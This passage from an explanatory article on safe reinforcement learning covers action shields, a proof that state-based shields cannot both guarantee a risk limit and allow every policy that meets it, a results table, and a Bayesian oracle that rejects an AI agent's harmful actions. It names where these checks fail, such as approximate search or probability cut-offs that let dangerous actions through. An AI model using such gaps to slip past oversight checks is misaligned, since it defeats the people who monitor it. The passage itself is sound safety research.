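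The solution may be hard to defend after an accident. The average risk is 0.5%, but whoever meets the robot when it takes the stairs faces the full risk of that route. If the owner insists on a policy without random choices, only the long route meets the limit. Finding the best policy of that kind can also be much harder in a large model.

### What a shield can guarantee

The designer can also leave the policy as it is and add a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a program that calculates the risk of every action in advance and allows those whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only the least risky one. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same risks to explain a shield's decisions. It calls a state safe if every action is acceptable,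 critical if only some are, dangerous if none is, and unsafe if the harm has already happened. With a threshold of 0.5%, the robot's depot is critical and the stairhead is dangerous.

Such a threshold doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that meets it. The proof uses their example with two states, where a policy can take the risky action in either state, but not both, without exceeding the limit. The shield decides based only on the current state. If it allows the risky action in both states, some policy exceeds the limit. If it blocks the action in one of them, it interferes with a policy that takes the risky action only there and so meets the limit.

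A designer thus has to give up some freedom to get a guarantee. Heck and colleagues build a shield that starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the system's choices and adds each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The table compares this shield with one that blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a fixed amount. Each system had a policy trained without regard to safety.

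| System | Risk without a shield | Limit | Fixed-amount shield: risk (actions allowed) | Guaranteed shield: risk (actions allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 10% | 0% (2%) | 10% (20%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 5% | 47.9% (100%) | 5% (85%) |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 20% | 24.0% (100%) | 20% (66%) |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 20% | 13.9% (92%) | 20% (74%) |

The fixed-amount shield blocked almost everything in the corridor and nothing in two other systems, where the policy broke the limit. On the large map it happened to work better than the guaranteed shield, but the designer could not have relied on that. A guaranteed shield can also learn while the system is in use, as long as it changes only between runs, because adding choices during a run breaks the guarantee.

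### Bounding the harm under several models

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that uses many hypotheses about how the world works instead of a single model. Before an AI system acts, a separate program weights the hypotheses by how well they fit the data and searches for one that is still plausible but predicts a high probability of harm. If that probability exceeds the limit, the program rejects the action.

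Suppose three hypotheses about the stairs remain plausible. One has a 50% weight and a fall rate of 0.5%, another has 45% and a rate of 1%, and the last has 5% and a rate of 3%. The weighted average is 0.85%, so with a limit of 2%, a program that used the average would allow a crossing. The cautious program uses the highest rate, 3%, and blocks it. More crossings would show which hypothesis is right, because wrong ones lose weight as data accumulate.

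Bengio and colleagues prove bounds of this kind on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis. The program must consider the true hypothesis or one close to it. It also has to search an enormous number of hypotheses before every action, and a program that approximates the search may miss the dangerous one. The program ignores hypotheses whose probability falls below a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 10% in the example, it would drop the 3% hypothesis and allow the crossing. Bengio and colleagues present the work as theory and list the open problems in turning it into a practical safeguard.
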